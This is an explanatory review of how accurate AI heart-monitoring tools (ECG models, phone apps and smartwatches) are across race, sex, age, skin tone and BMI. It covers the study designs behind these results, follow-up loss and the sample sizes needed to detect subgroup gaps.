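A higher value means the device better separates people with the condition from those without it. The value was 43.4 in patients in their fifties, 25.8 in those under 40 and 16.3 in those aged 80 or over. The device missed more cases in the youngest group and raised more false alarms in the oldest.

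Two groups can have the same odds ratio but very different error rates. For example, a sensitivity of 90% with a specificity of 70% gives an odds ratio of 21, and so does a sensitivity of 70% with a specificity of 90%. Finding no difference in odds ratios by sex or race therefore does not mean that the groups have the same rates of missed cases and false alarms.

The software could not process 2,040 of the 16,000 ECGs, mostly because of the recording machines' filter settings. If each hospital supplied 4,000 records, as planned, Montefiore in New York lost 32% of its records, while the other three lost between 1% and 15%. Montefiore also supplied more than half of the Black and Hispanic patients in the final sample, so those groups were probably more likely than others to get no result.

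When Carter and colleagues counted every rejected ECG as an error, overall sensitivity fell to 76.5% and specificity to 72.7%. The same calculation by race would have shown how much the rejections affected accuracy in each group.

### More false alarms in men at one threshold

*Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope* (Guo, Pressman and colleagues, 2025) reports unequal errors at a fixed threshold in a test on 2,960 patients at four American health networks. The stethoscope records a single-lead ECG and heart sounds for 15 seconds, and neural networks convert them into one score for low ejection fraction. The researchers had set the threshold beforehand on other patients.

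Specificity was 73.6% in men and 81.8% in women (74.4% and 81.9% in a table in the same paper). At the first pair of rates, the device would wrongly flag 264 of 1,000 men without the condition and 182 of 1,000 women without it. Sensitivity was 79.5% in men and 73.8% in women, but that difference is uncertain because only 70 women had the condition.

This pattern barely shows in the odds ratios, which are about 11.3 for men and 12.7 for women when calculated from the table. The device therefore separates people with and without the condition about equally well in each sex. The errors may be unequal because men tend to score higher, as group A did in the invented example.

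The width of the QRS complex may be part of the cause. It was wide in 49% of patients with a false alarm and 13% of those the device correctly cleared. Women have narrower QRS complexes on average, so fewer of them would reach the width that seems to trigger false alarms. Guo and colleagues do not report how common wide complexes were in each sex, so readers cannot check this.

A higher threshold for men would reduce their false alarms but miss more men with weak hearts. Low ejection fraction was about twice as common in the men (9.6%) as in the women (4.6%). The right threshold depends on how much worse a missed case is than an unnecessary ultrasound scan. Nine of the paper's authors work for the stethoscope's maker and hold shares in it.

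### Heart-failure prediction in young Black patients

Kaur, Hughes and colleagues (2023), in *Race, Sex and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning*, examined both single traits and combinations of traits. They trained a model at Stanford to predict from an ECG who would develop heart failure within five years, and tested it on 160,312 ECGs. The AUROC ranged only from 0.77 to 0.79 across White, Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, and was 0.78 in women and 0.77 in men.

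The results for patients aged up to 40 were much less even:

| Patients aged up to 40 | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.80 | 0.78–0.81 |
| Hispanic | 0.81 | 0.79–0.83 |
| Asian | 0.82 | 0.79–0.85 |
| Black | 0.69 | 0.64–0.75 |

Among young Black women, the AUROC was also 0.69, well below that of young women in the other groups. Kaur and colleagues emphasise this result but found no significant difference between young Black women and young Black men. The evidence for lower accuracy in young Black patients is therefore stronger than the evidence that the problem is specific to women.

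Testing by race alone missed the problem partly because young Black patients are a small share of all Black patients with heart failure. Heart failure developed in 8.7% of patients aged 40 or under, compared with 35.6% of those over 80. The AUROC for a whole racial group also includes many easy pairs, such as a sick 75-year-old and a healthy 25-year-old, which can raise the figure.

Errors can also cancel out. In this invented example, each of the four groups has the same number of cases:

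| Sensitivity | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| White | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The model misses three times as many cases among Black women as among Black men, but reporting its results by sex alone or by race alone would show no gap.

Kaur and colleagues suggest that harmless features of some Black women's ECGs may contribute. Healthy young Black women can have flattened ST segments (the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave) or unusual T waves, which might indicate disease in a White patient. Most of the model's training patients were White, so it may have learned to associate these features with disease. In one example, a young Black woman with an inverted T wave got a high risk score but did not develop heart failure.

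This explanation accounts for false alarms better than for missed cases. Yet in the calibration results, Black patients, especially Black women, developed heart failure more often than the model predicted. Another cause could be the higher rate of heart failure among Black patients, 23.3% over five years compared with 18.3% among White patients. If two people have similar ECGs but different underlying risks, a model that uses only the ECG will tend to underestimate the higher risk. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the error, since its discussion also describes overdiagnosis in Black and Hispanic men.

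The researchers tried several remedies. Training a separate model for each racial group did not close the gap, and neither did training on equal numbers of patients from each group. Both methods reduced the amount of training data, which could have offset any benefit. Giving the model each patient's race, age and sex narrowed the gap, but partly by making predictions worse for the other groups.

Separate thresholds helped more. The best single threshold for everyone was 0.20. Lowering it to 0.15 for young Black women raised sensitivity by 21 percentage points and the share of correct flags by 3 points. The second increase is surprising because a lower threshold usually reduces that share, and it may be due to small numbers. The paper does not report testing these thresholds on new patients, so the benefit could be smaller in practice.

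### Race and sex gaps in a 2026 heart-failure study

Patel and colleagues worked on a similar task in patients who all had hypertension or a previous heart attack, with a median follow-up of 30.9 months. In all three models, the C-index differed by less than 0.009 between the sexes, much less than it did between racial groups. The pretrained model had the smallest gap between racial groups, and every model was most accurate in Black patients.

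Patel and colleagues suggest that the higher rate of heart failure in Black patients (16.4%, compared with 10.4% in White patients and 7.0% in Asian patients) may have helped. More cases give a model more comparisons to learn from in that group. They did not split the racial groups by age or sex, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the Stanford finding about young Black patients. A model could rank Black patients well overall and still do poorly in those under 40.

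### An amyloidosis result based on eight patients

In cardiac amyloidosis, abnormal protein builds up in the heart and stiffens it. *Postdevelopment Performance and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiogram* (Harmon, Mangold and colleagues, 2023) tested an ECG model for detecting the disease on 440 patients who had it and 6,600 who did not. The model's AUROC was 0.84 overall but 0.66 in Hispanic patients.

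Only eight Hispanic patients had the disease, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC ran from 0.42 to 0.90, so the model could be worse than chance in Hispanic patients or better than its overall average. Each of the eight accounts for one-eighth of the AUROC, so one unusual ECG among them could move it by up to 0.125. The abstract nevertheless lists lower performance in "ethnically diverse populations" among its conclusions. There are too few data to show that the model fails in Hispanic patients, and more of them need to be tested.

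### Little evidence on BMI

Obesity changes the ECG enough for software to detect. Li, Patel and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to estimate body mass index (BMI) from 36,856 ECGs in UK Biobank, a large British health study (*Neural networks applied to 12-lead electrocardiograms predict body mass index, visceral adiposity*). So BMI could plausibly affect the accuracy of disease models, but researchers have to measure this directly.

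The larger studies had the data to compare accuracy by BMI. In the four-hospital test by Carter and colleagues, 37% of patients with a recorded BMI were obese, but they describe no subgroup analysis by BMI. In the stethoscope study, 52% of patients were obese. Guo and colleagues added BMI, age, sex and pacemaker status to the device's output, which raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.87, but they did not report accuracy by BMI class.

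The prediction that BMI affects ECG models of heart disease therefore remains largely untested. The PPG results from Boston do not test it, because they come from a different signal and task.

### Who receives an ECG and a follow-up test

Most patients in these studies had tests because a doctor thought they needed them. Harmon and colleagues' check of the Mayo model started with 230,661 people who had an ECG in 2019 but used only 44,986 of them, about one in five, mainly because it required a heart ultrasound within two weeks of the ECG. The excluded patients may have been healthier, but some may have had a weak heart that nobody looked for.

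This selection can create a gap between groups or hide one. In the four-hospital study, the device flagged 92% of patients with an ejection fraction of 30% or less, but the published totals imply that it flagged only 77% of those between 31% and 40%. Suppose that half the cases in one group are in the more severe range, compared with 80% in another group whose doctors send them for an ultrasound later. Sensitivity would be about 85% in the first group and 89% in the second, so the device would seem to work better for the patients who received worse care.

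Delayed diagnosis can also distort the labels. Lewontin, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Diagnosis of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy with AI-ECG and Differences Based on Ethnicity*, ran a model on old ECGs from patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. Relative to the date of clinical diagnosis, the model flagged Black patients almost three years earlier on average than White patients. The researchers think doctors probably diagnosed the Black patients late. A study that relied on the diagnoses recorded at the time of each ECG would count those early flags as false alarms, making the model seem less accurate in Black patients.

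The Stanford study has a related weakness because it included only patients with enough follow-up to show whether they developed heart failure. This rule could exclude people who moved away, lost their insurance or went to another hospital, and the share excluded may differ by race.

Hospital results may also not carry over to the general public. *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction* reports a test of the Mayo model on 4,277 adults from a population study in two Russian cities. The AUROC was 0.82, but sensitivity at the hospital threshold was 26.9%, compared with 86.3% in the model's original test. *Importance of external validation and subgroup analysis of artificial intelligence* (Yagi, Goto and colleagues, 2022) also describes an unexpected drop in performance when a low-ejection-fraction model was applied to new patients.

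Population studies avoid much of the selection problem because participants have an ECG and an ultrasound whether or not a doctor suspects disease. However, they include few cases. Only about 26 of the Russian participants (0.6%) had a low ejection fraction, which is too few to compare the model's sensitivity across several groups.

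## Phone and watch detectors compared with ECG, and results from mass use

Researchers test phone and watch detectors in two ways. In a device trial, every participant uses the device and also has an ECG, so researchers can check whether each result is correct. In a mass-use study, hundreds of thousands of owners turn on the detector, and researchers send an ECG recorder only to the people it flags.

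In two device trials, FibriCheck missed far more AF in people with dark skin and a wrist-worn monitor missed far more in Black participants, but both results probably depend on a few people. In mass use, a study of Fitbit users flagged for possible AF confirmed it in 2.2% of Black and 7.7% of White participants. That difference is weak evidence about the device's accuracy, because most flagged people never returned an ECG recording.

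### FibriCheck by skin tone, BMI and hypertension

Sollee and colleagues recruited heart patients at five hospitals in Belgium and the United States. Each of the 236 people in the analysis used the app on ten phones in turn, with up to three attempts per phone if the app rejected the signal. Staff took a 12-lead ECG during the third and eighth phone recordings, and at least two heart-rhythm specialists read it. Sixty participants were in AF.

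The trial measured the app's accuracy twice, first on its own and then after a technician had reviewed each recording.

| Group | Sensitivity, app alone (95% confidence interval) | Sensitivity after review | Specificity, app alone | Specificity after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 97.6% (95.7–98.8) | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Medium skin | 100% (94.7–100) | 100% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Dark skin | 79.6% (65.7–89.8) | 93.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
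| BMI below 30 | 98.2% (96.1–99.3) | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| BMI 30 or above | 93.7% (89.9–96.5) | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| No history of hypertension | 96.8% (93.2–98.8) | 98.4% | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| History of hypertension | 96.1% (93.6–97.8) | 99.2% | 99.1% | 98.9% |

The paper gives percentages and intervals but no counts, though only a narrow range of counts fits them. Counts inferred from these figures show that the app missed about 10 of 49 AF recordings from participants with dark skin, none of 68 from those with medium skin and 11 of 456 from those with pale skin. Participants with dark skin therefore accounted for 9% of the AF recordings and nearly half of the misses.

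Each person made up to ten recordings, so the 49 probably came from only five or six people. One person whose pulse the app misread on every phone could account for all ten misses. The published interval does not allow for this, because it was calculated as if each recording came from a different person.

The trial aimed for 15–20% of participants to have skin type IV or darker, and 20% did. But sensitivity is measured only in people who are in AF, and the trial set no separate skin-tone target for them. Of the 32 participants with dark skin, roughly one in six was in AF, compared with one in four overall.

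The BMI gap was smaller but is based on more people. The percentages imply about 15 misses in participants with a BMI of 30 or above and 6 in the rest. Since 10 of these 21 misses came from people with dark skin, at least four must have come from people with both dark skin and a high BMI. Sollee and colleagues do not report results for this combination, so a few heavier participants with dark skin may have contributed to both gaps.

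A history of hypertension made almost no difference. The paper's abstract also lists stroke among the conditions that did not affect performance, yet sensitivity was 89.9% in participants who had had a stroke and 97.4% in the others. That gap is wider than the BMI gap, which the abstract reports as a reduction. The trial included 93 women and 143 men, but the paper gives no results by sex.

Some of the misses may have been less serious than they seem, because the analysis counted both "regular" and "unclassified" results as negative. A person in AF who is told their rhythm is regular may feel reassured, while an "unclassified" result could prompt another recording. The paper does not separate the two results.

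### What technician review changed

A technician reviewed each recording within 48 hours, without seeing the app's result or any information about the patient. Technicians used the pulse trace, the tachogram and the Poincaré plot, and their reading overruled the app's. In participants with dark skin, about 3 misses in 48 recordings remained after this review.

The technicians worked from the same signals as the app, so the irregular pulse was detectable despite dark skin in most of the recordings that the app missed. The software misinterpreted those signals, perhaps because its training data included few such recordings or because its decision threshold was too high for them. Either problem would be easier to correct than a camera's failure to pick up the pulse.

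Review also lowered overall specificity from 99.3% to 98.7%, which nearly doubled the false-alarm rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 60 of them with AF, review finds about one more case but increases false alarms from about 7 to about 12, so the share of flags that are correct falls from 90.1% to 82.9%.

If the trial's estimates are right, review reduces the misses from about 20 to about 6 in every 100 AF recordings from people with dark skin. Users who get only the automatic result do not have this protection. Taking a second recording would help them if the misses were random, since two in a row would then occur only about 4% of the time. It would help much less if the app kept misreading the same person's pulse.

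Sollee and colleagues present technician review as an advantage over consumer products without it, and conclude that this review "can successfully mitigate" the effects of skin tone and obesity. The results support this conclusion for this small sample, but only one technician read each recording, so the trial did not measure how often two technicians would agree.

### A wrist device with lower sensitivity in Black participants

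In a conference abstract reviewing research on PPG and skin pigmentation, Li, Luo and Zhang cite a validation study of 111 people in which interval-level sensitivity was 67.5% in Black participants and 97.2% in White participants. They do not name the study, but its size and unusual measure match *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Continuous, Real-Time Detection* (Poh, Battisti and colleagues, 2023).

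That trial tested the Verily Study Watch on people with paroxysmal AF, which comes and goes. They wore the watch for a median of 18.3 hours a day, together with an ECG patch that recorded for up to 14 days. The researchers compared the watch with the patch over 15-minute intervals. Across 91,857 intervals, the watch's sensitivity was 96.1% and its specificity was 98.1%.

Neither abstract gives the number of Black participants with AF, but the overall result allows a rough estimate of their share of the AF intervals. If the watch worked as well in everyone else as in White participants, and the overall figure pools all the intervals, Black participants supplied (97.2 − 96.1) ÷ (97.2 − 67.5), or about 4%, of the AF intervals. In a trial of 111 people, that could easily be the recordings of four people or fewer. Each participant supplied more than 800 intervals on average, so one person with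 long episodes and a poor signal could have determined the result for Black participants.

Missing a third of the intervals also does not mean missing a third of the patients. A watch that detected 67.5% of the 24 intervals in a six-hour episode would still flag about 16. The patient would probably get a diagnosis, but the watch would underestimate their time in AF. If the low figure instead came from one patient whose AF the watch hardly detected, that patient might get no diagnosis.

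The direction of the gap fits the earlier prediction that differences by skin tone would be largest in devices worn on a moving arm. There is still too little evidence to estimate the size of the gap in other Black users. The US regulator, the FDA, cleared the watch in July 2022. Sollee and colleagues' list of cleared devices gives a single sensitivity for it, 96.1%, which does not show any difference by race. Several of the trial's authors worked for Verily or for iRhythm, the patch's maker, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinical smart watch finds success at identifying atrial fibrillation*.

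### Apple's rhythm notifications

The Apple Watch also checks the pulse for AF in the background and gives users an automatic result. Innolitics, which republishes FDA clearance documents, summarises a trial in which 573 people with and without a history of AF wore the watch and an ECG patch for up to 13 days. In the main analysis of 432 people, the watch flagged 124 of the 140 with AF (88.6%) and 2 of the 292 without it. These figures are per person, while Verily's are per 15-minute interval, so the two are not comparable.

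Apple says it tested the algorithm on a range of skin types and tones. According to Innolitics, the clearance summary for the feature's first version reports "no clinically relevant difference" between the lightest and darkest skin types. The summary lists this as a bench-testing result and gives no sensitivity for either skin type, so readers cannot tell how large a difference Apple would have considered relevant.

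### Apple's hypertension notifications

Apple has published more about a feature that checks for high blood pressure, which uses the same PPG sensor but does not classify heart rhythms. According to Apple (2025), the watch records 60 seconds of pulse signal about every two hours while the wearer is still. A neural network extracts features from each recording, and simpler models convert them into a risk score. The software averages the scores over 30 days, excluding those from sleep, and sends a notification if the average passes a threshold, which Apple set high to limit false alarms.

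In the validation study, participants without a diagnosis of hypertension wore the watch and measured their blood pressure at home twice a day for 30 days. Of the 1,863 people analysed, 585 had hypertension by their cuff readings.

| Average home blood pressure | Share who got a notification |
|---|---|
| Normal | 4.7% |
| Elevated | 17.2% |
| Stage 1 hypertension | 29.6% |
| Stage 2 hypertension | 53.7% |

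Overall sensitivity was 41.2% and specificity was 92.3%. Innolitics' *Hypertension Notification Feature (HTNF)* (2025) reports a lower specificity of 86.4% over two years, because each further 30-day period is another chance for a false alarm.

Apple presents the subgroup results as charts of ratios between groups, without listing each group's sensitivity. After adjustment, sensitivity in people under 60 was 0.69 times that in older people, and specificity was 1.09 times as high. Sensitivity was also lower, and specificity higher, in people with a BMI below 30 than in heavier people. Apple reports no clinically meaningful difference by sex, race or skin tone after adjustment. The Innolitics summary extends that statement to age and BMI, which does not match Apple's account.

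Apple suggests that older and heavier people may have more advanced disease. But a single threshold also produces higher sensitivity and lower specificity when one group's scores run higher, as in the invented example of groups A and B. The software may be responding partly to signs of age and body size in the pulse wave. If so, a younger, leaner person with hypertension would be less likely to get a notification than an older, heavier person with the same blood pressure.

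The adjustment, which estimates how groups would compare if they had the same age, sex, BMI and blood pressure, also matters for race. Asian participants were younger than the others (43.0 years on average, compared with 50.9) and had a lower BMI (27.7 compared with 30.9). Apple reports that their results were on par with everyone else's after adjustment for these differences, which is evidence against a separate effect of being Asian. But the watch applies no such adjustment before notifying someone, so unadjusted results better describe what users experience.

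Exclusions may have hidden another difference. People with the two darkest skin types made up 15.1% of the 2,229 people enrolled but 12.2% of the 1,863 analysed, so Apple must have excluded about 32% of them, compared with about 14% of everyone else. Apple excluded people for too little watch data, too little cuff data or serious departures from the protocol, but does not break down these reasons by group. If weak signals were a common reason, the analysis omitted many of the people for whom the watch works worst.

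The table of participants also contains an error. It lists more women among those analysed (54.5%, or about 1,015) than among those enrolled (43.1%, or about 961).

A research letter in JAMA estimated that, across the US population, about 69% of people who got a hypertension notification from the watch would have hypertension, and about 79% of those who did not get one would be free of it, MedTech Dive reports. The results varied by age, race and ethnicity. The researchers applied the feature's published accuracy to population statistics, and hypertension is more common in some groups, so this variation does not show that the watch reads some groups' pulses less well.

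The share of notifications that are correct depends on how common undiagnosed hypertension is. A notification multiplies the odds of hypertension by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. epocrates' *Smartwatch hypertension alerts show promise but miss many cases* (2026) gives this ratio as 5.35. At that accuracy, 49% of notifications would be correct in a group where 15% have undiagnosed hypertension, compared with 78% in a group where 40% have it.

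### The Fitbit Heart Study, step by step

*Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices* (Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues, 2022) tested Fitbit's AF software on 455,699 American users who reported no earlier diagnosis. The software analysed the pulse in overlapping five-minute stretches, and only when the wearer was still. It sent a notification after 11 irregular stretches in a row, which takes at least 30 minutes.

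Flagged users could then book a video appointment with a doctor, and eligible ones received an ECG patch by post to wear for a week. The table shows how many people in each group reached each step, with percentages of the previous column in brackets.

| Group | Enrolled | Flagged | Usable patch | AF on patch | Confirmed, as a share of flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 455,699 | 4,728 (1.0%) | 1,057 (22.4%) | 340 (32.2%) | 7.2% |
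| White | 333,496 | 3,812 (1.1%) | 906 (23.8%) | 293 (32.3%) | 7.7% |
| Black | 23,874 | 180 (0.8%) | 24 (13.3%) | 4 (16.7%) | 2.2% |
| Hispanic | 35,268 | 166 (0.5%) | 31 (18.7%) | 10 (32.3%) | 6.0% |
| Asian | 13,029 | 69 (0.5%) | 5 (7.2%) | 3 (60.0%) | 4.3% |
| Women | 322,131 | 2,005 (0.6%) | 510 (25.4%) | 142 (27.8%) | 7.1% |
| Men | 132,334 | 2,713 (2.1%) | 545 (20.1%) | 198 (36.3%) | 7.3% |
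| BMI 30 or above | 174,446 | 2,030 (1.2%) | 399 (19.7%) | 126 (31.6%) | 6.2% |
| Hypertension | 110,915 | 2,025 (1.8%) | 420 (20.7%) | 136 (32.4%) | 6.7% |

The last column is the screening yield, the share of flagged people in whom the study confirmed AF. Li, Luo and Zhang cite the yields of 2.2% and 7.7% as a difference by race, while noting that the study did not report diagnostic accuracy or a statistical test for them. The yield is a product of three shares:

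yield = share who return a usable patch × share of those people who have AF × share of those with AF whose AF appears during the patch week

The second share depends partly on how many false alarms the software raises and partly on how common AF is.

Patch return accounts for nearly half of the gap in relative terms. If Black participants had returned usable patches as often as White participants, and the same share of those patches had shown AF, their yield would have been 4.0%. People who did not return a patch may still have had AF. Some took the notification to their own doctor, and 26.9% of flagged survey respondents who skipped the study's video appointment later reported a new AF diagnosis. The study also excluded 142 people at the appointment because they already had AF or took anticoagulants.

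The rest of the gap comes from the patch results, and only 24 patches came from Black participants. A standard 95% confidence interval for 4 in 24 runs from 5% to 37%, which includes the 32% for White participants.

AF prevalence could also differ. Merid and Volpe (2023) point out in *Race Correction and Algorithmic Bias in Atrial Fibrillation Wearable Technologies* that doctors diagnose AF less often in Black patients than in White patients, although Black patients have more risk factors. UW Medicine describes the lower reported prevalence as a paradox. Missed diagnoses may explain some of it. In the Fitbit study, the software flagged fewer Black participants, which could be explained by a lower rate of AF, a younger group of users or poorer detection.

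False alarms are hard to count because when the patch records no AF, the notification may have been wrong or the AF may have stopped before the patch week. People put on the patch a median of 18.6 days after the notification, and about half of the notifications came from pulse data recorded before enrollment. Someone who has AF for a few hours each month could easily have none during the patch week.

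### Why yield does not measure accuracy

A watch can be equally accurate in two groups but have very different yields. In an invented example, groups C and D each have 100,000 people. In both, the watch flags 60% of people with undiagnosed AF and wrongly flags 0.4% of the others. AF is less common in group D, and fewer people there return a patch.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People with undiagnosed AF | 1,000 | 400 |
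| Correctly flagged | 600 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 396 | 398 |
| All flagged | 996 | 638 |
| Patches returned (a quarter in C, an eighth in D) | 249 | 80 |
| Patches from people with AF | 150 | 30 |
| AF appears during the week (half) | 75 | 15 |
| Yield | 7.5% | 2.4% |

These yields are close to the real figures for White and Black participants, even though the watch in the example is equally accurate for everyone. A real difference in accuracy could produce the same yields, so the example does not prove that the Fitbit software was equally accurate in both groups.

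Equal yields would not prove equal accuracy either. If the watch could not read the pulse of half the people in group C, it would never flag them. It would correctly flag 300 people instead of 600 and wrongly flag 198 instead of 396. Sensitivity would fall from 60% to 30%, but the yield would still be 7.5%, because its calculation excludes people the watch never flags. A sensor that fails on dark skin could cause such misses.

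In the Fitbit results, yields were almost identical for men and women, although the steps behind them differed. The software flagged men more than three times as often as women, and a larger share of the men's patches showed AF. Women offset these differences by returning more usable patches.

Lubitz and colleagues report two measures of accuracy, both in people the software had already flagged. During the week these people wore a patch, the software flagged 225 of them again while their ECG was readable, and 221 of those were in AF. The positive predictive value was therefore 98.2%, and it was similar in men and women. It is probably higher than it would be for a first notification, because AF is more common among people who have already been flagged. The researchers also analysed this value by age and stroke risk, but not by race, as Merid and Volpe note.

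The software flagged 230 of the 340 people whose patch showed AF, a sensitivity of 67.6%. The patch counted episodes as short as 30 seconds, while the software needed at least 30 minutes, so it was bound to miss some. The figure could also be too high for users in general, because everyone in the calculation had a pulse that the software had already been able to read and flag. Someone whose pulse it could never read would not have received a patch.

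Three-quarters of the flags during the patch week came while people slept. Analyzing only still periods removes most of the interference from movement, which should reduce any gap caused by a weak signal. But the software can then miss people whose AF occurs only when they are active. Of the people whose patch recorded AF, 22.1% had it only while awake.

### Who dropped out of the Apple Heart Study

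The Apple Heart Study, which followed 419,297 people, also lost most of those it flagged. The watch flagged 2,161 people, and 945 of them completed a first video appointment, according to the *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS collaborative statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management*. Only 450 returned a patch with usable data. The watch flagged 86 of these 450 again while they wore the patch, and 72 of the 86 were in AF, according to *Accuracy of the Apple watch for detection of AF*.

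In *Racial and Ethnic Representation and Study Engagement*, Nguyen, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared the odds that flagged participants from different groups would complete the first appointment. After adjustment for other characteristics and illnesses, the odds were 0.61 times as high for Black participants as for White participants, 0.62 times as high for Hispanic participants and 0.40 times as high for Asian participants. If 45% of White participants completed the appointment, the corresponding figures for similar participants would be about 33% for Black participants, 34% for Hispanic participants and 25% for Asian participants.

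Among people who completed the first appointment, patch return did not differ significantly by race, so the main loss of participants came between the notification and that appointment, before anyone had an ECG. This supports the view that unequal follow-up contributed to the gap in the Fitbit study, where Black and Asian participants also returned the fewest patches. Nguyen and colleagues studied participation, not accuracy, so their results do not show whether the watch detected AF equally well in each group.

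### Many users but few reference ECGs

All 236 people analysed in the FibriCheck trial had a reference ECG, compared with 1,057 of 455,699 (about 0.2%) in the Fitbit study and 0.1% in the Apple Heart Study. The Fitbit study was nearly 2,000 times as large as the FibriCheck trial but confirmed AF in only four Black participants. FibriCheck's result for dark skin came from about five people with AF, so neither study had enough cases for a reliable comparison.

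A device trial can measure missed cases because researchers give every participant an ECG, but the participants are often heart patients using the device under supervision. Data from mass use cover ordinary people in daily life and show how often the software flags them and whether they then seek care. These data cannot show how many cases the software misses unless some unflagged people also have an ECG. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*, a commentary on smartwatch screening, describes the watches' sensitivity in different populations as unknown.

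Sending patches to a random sample of unflagged users would fill the gap in principle, but inefficiently. In group C, 400 of the 99,004 unflagged people have AF that the watch missed. A thousand patches would reach about four of them, and a week of monitoring would detect AF in about two.

Recruiting people who already have AF provides many more cases, as in Apple's trial of 573 people, and researchers could recruit similar numbers from each skin-tone group. The results might not fully apply to undiagnosed AF, which may come in shorter or rarer episodes, but there would be enough detected and missed cases for a useful comparison between groups.

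## Why differences in small subgroups are hard to interpret

The smaller the gap in accuracy between two groups, the more people with AF a study needs in each group to detect it. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 95% from one of 90% takes about 430 people with AF per group, but the FibriCheck result for dark skin came from about five people. With so few people, large gaps can appear by chance, especially when researchers treat several recordings from one person as separate evidence or compare many groups at once. Chance matters less in a larger study, but even a precisely measured gap can come from differences in the patients' illnesses or in how staff labelled the recordings.

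### How precisely a study measures sensitivity

Researchers test a device on a sample of people with AF, and another sample would give a slightly different sensitivity. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well. The usual approximation is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the measured sensitivity and n is the number of AF cases, each from a different person. The formula does not include people without AF, so a study can enrol thousands of people and still measure sensitivity imprecisely if few of them have AF. The table gives the intervals for a device that detects 90% of cases.

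| AF cases | Detected | Approximate interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 71.4–108.6% | 55.5–99.7% |
| 50 | 45 | 81.7–98.3% | 78.2–96.7% |
| 500 | 450 | 87.4–92.6% | 87.0–92.5% |

With ten cases, the approximation gives a range that includes impossible values above 100%. The exact method, called Clopper–Pearson, avoids this by using the probability of each possible number of detected cases. Its lower limit is the true sensitivity at which the AI would detect nine or more of ten cases in only 2.5% of studies, and its upper limit is the true sensitivity at which it would detect nine or fewer in only 2.5% of studies.

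The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model*, report a similar pattern for an ECG model that detects conditions such as faulty valves and heart failure. The AUROC interval was 0.793–0.834 for 1,569 White patients and 0.779–0.899 for 153 Asian patients. The second interval is 2.9 times as wide as the first, close to the 3.2 expected from the square-root rule.

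Zhou and colleagues attribute the wide interval to the small sample, not to lower accuracy in Asian patients. This is reasonable because the estimated AUROC for Asian patients, 0.841, was the highest of any ethnic group. But the interval is wide enough that the true AUROC could be below the White patients' 0.815, so the result only weakly supports the paper's claim of robust performance across populations.

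### How many cases it takes to detect a gap

If two groups have n cases each and true sensitivities p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the measured gap (its typical chance variation) is:

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance about 5% of the time when the groups are equal. They also want a good chance of detecting a real gap, and 80% is a common target for this chance, called power. To reach it, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors beyond the 1.96 line, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives:

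n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For sensitivities of 95% and 90%, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375 and the squared gap is 0.0025, so each group needs about 430 cases. If 5% of the people in each group have AF, researchers must screen about 8,600 people per group to find 430 cases. If one group makes up a tenth of the people who enrol, researchers must screen about 86,000 people in total.

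Researchers need far fewer cases to detect a wide gap, with about 73 per group enough to distinguish 95% sensitivity from 80%. Adding cases from the larger group helps only up to a point, because the estimate for the smaller group remains uncertain. Even with unlimited cases in a larger group with 95% sensitivity, researchers would need about 280 cases in a smaller group with 90% sensitivity to detect the difference.

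A study with 50 cases per group would detect a gap between 95% and 90% accuracy only about 16% of the time. The result would be statistically significant only if the measured gap were at least 10 points, twice the true size. Small studies therefore miss most modest gaps and exaggerate the ones they report as significant.

### Ten recordings from one person are not ten people

These calculations assume that every recording comes from a different person. If software misreads someone's pulse once, it may do so again, so a second recording adds less information than a new person would. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

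design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of recordings per person, and ρ measures how alike the results for one person are. When ρ is 0, a miss on one recording doesn't help predict misses on the same person's other recordings, and when ρ is 1, the software gets all of a person's recordings right or all of them wrong. Dividing the total number of recordings by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent recordings that would provide the same precision.

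Sollee and colleagues report a sensitivity of 79.6% for dark skin, with a confidence interval of 65.7–89.8%. This exactly matches the Clopper–Pearson interval for 39 detections in 49 recordings, which makes no allowance for repeated recordings from the same person. The paper does not report ρ or how many people the 49 recordings came from, so the table includes several possible values. Its intervals use the Wilson formula, which works with fractional sample sizes and gives 66–89% for 49 independent recordings.

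| People | Recordings each | Effective sample if ρ = 0.2 | Interval | Effective sample if ρ = 0.5 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 | 28 | 61–91% | 17 | 56–92% |
| 7 | 7.0 | 22 | 59–91% | 12 | 52–93% |
| 5 | 9.8 | 18 | 57–92% | 9 | 47–94% |

The last row is the most likely because nearly everyone in the trial used all ten phones. If one person accounts for all the misses, the result amounts to four successes in five people, and the exact confidence interval runs from 28% to 99%.

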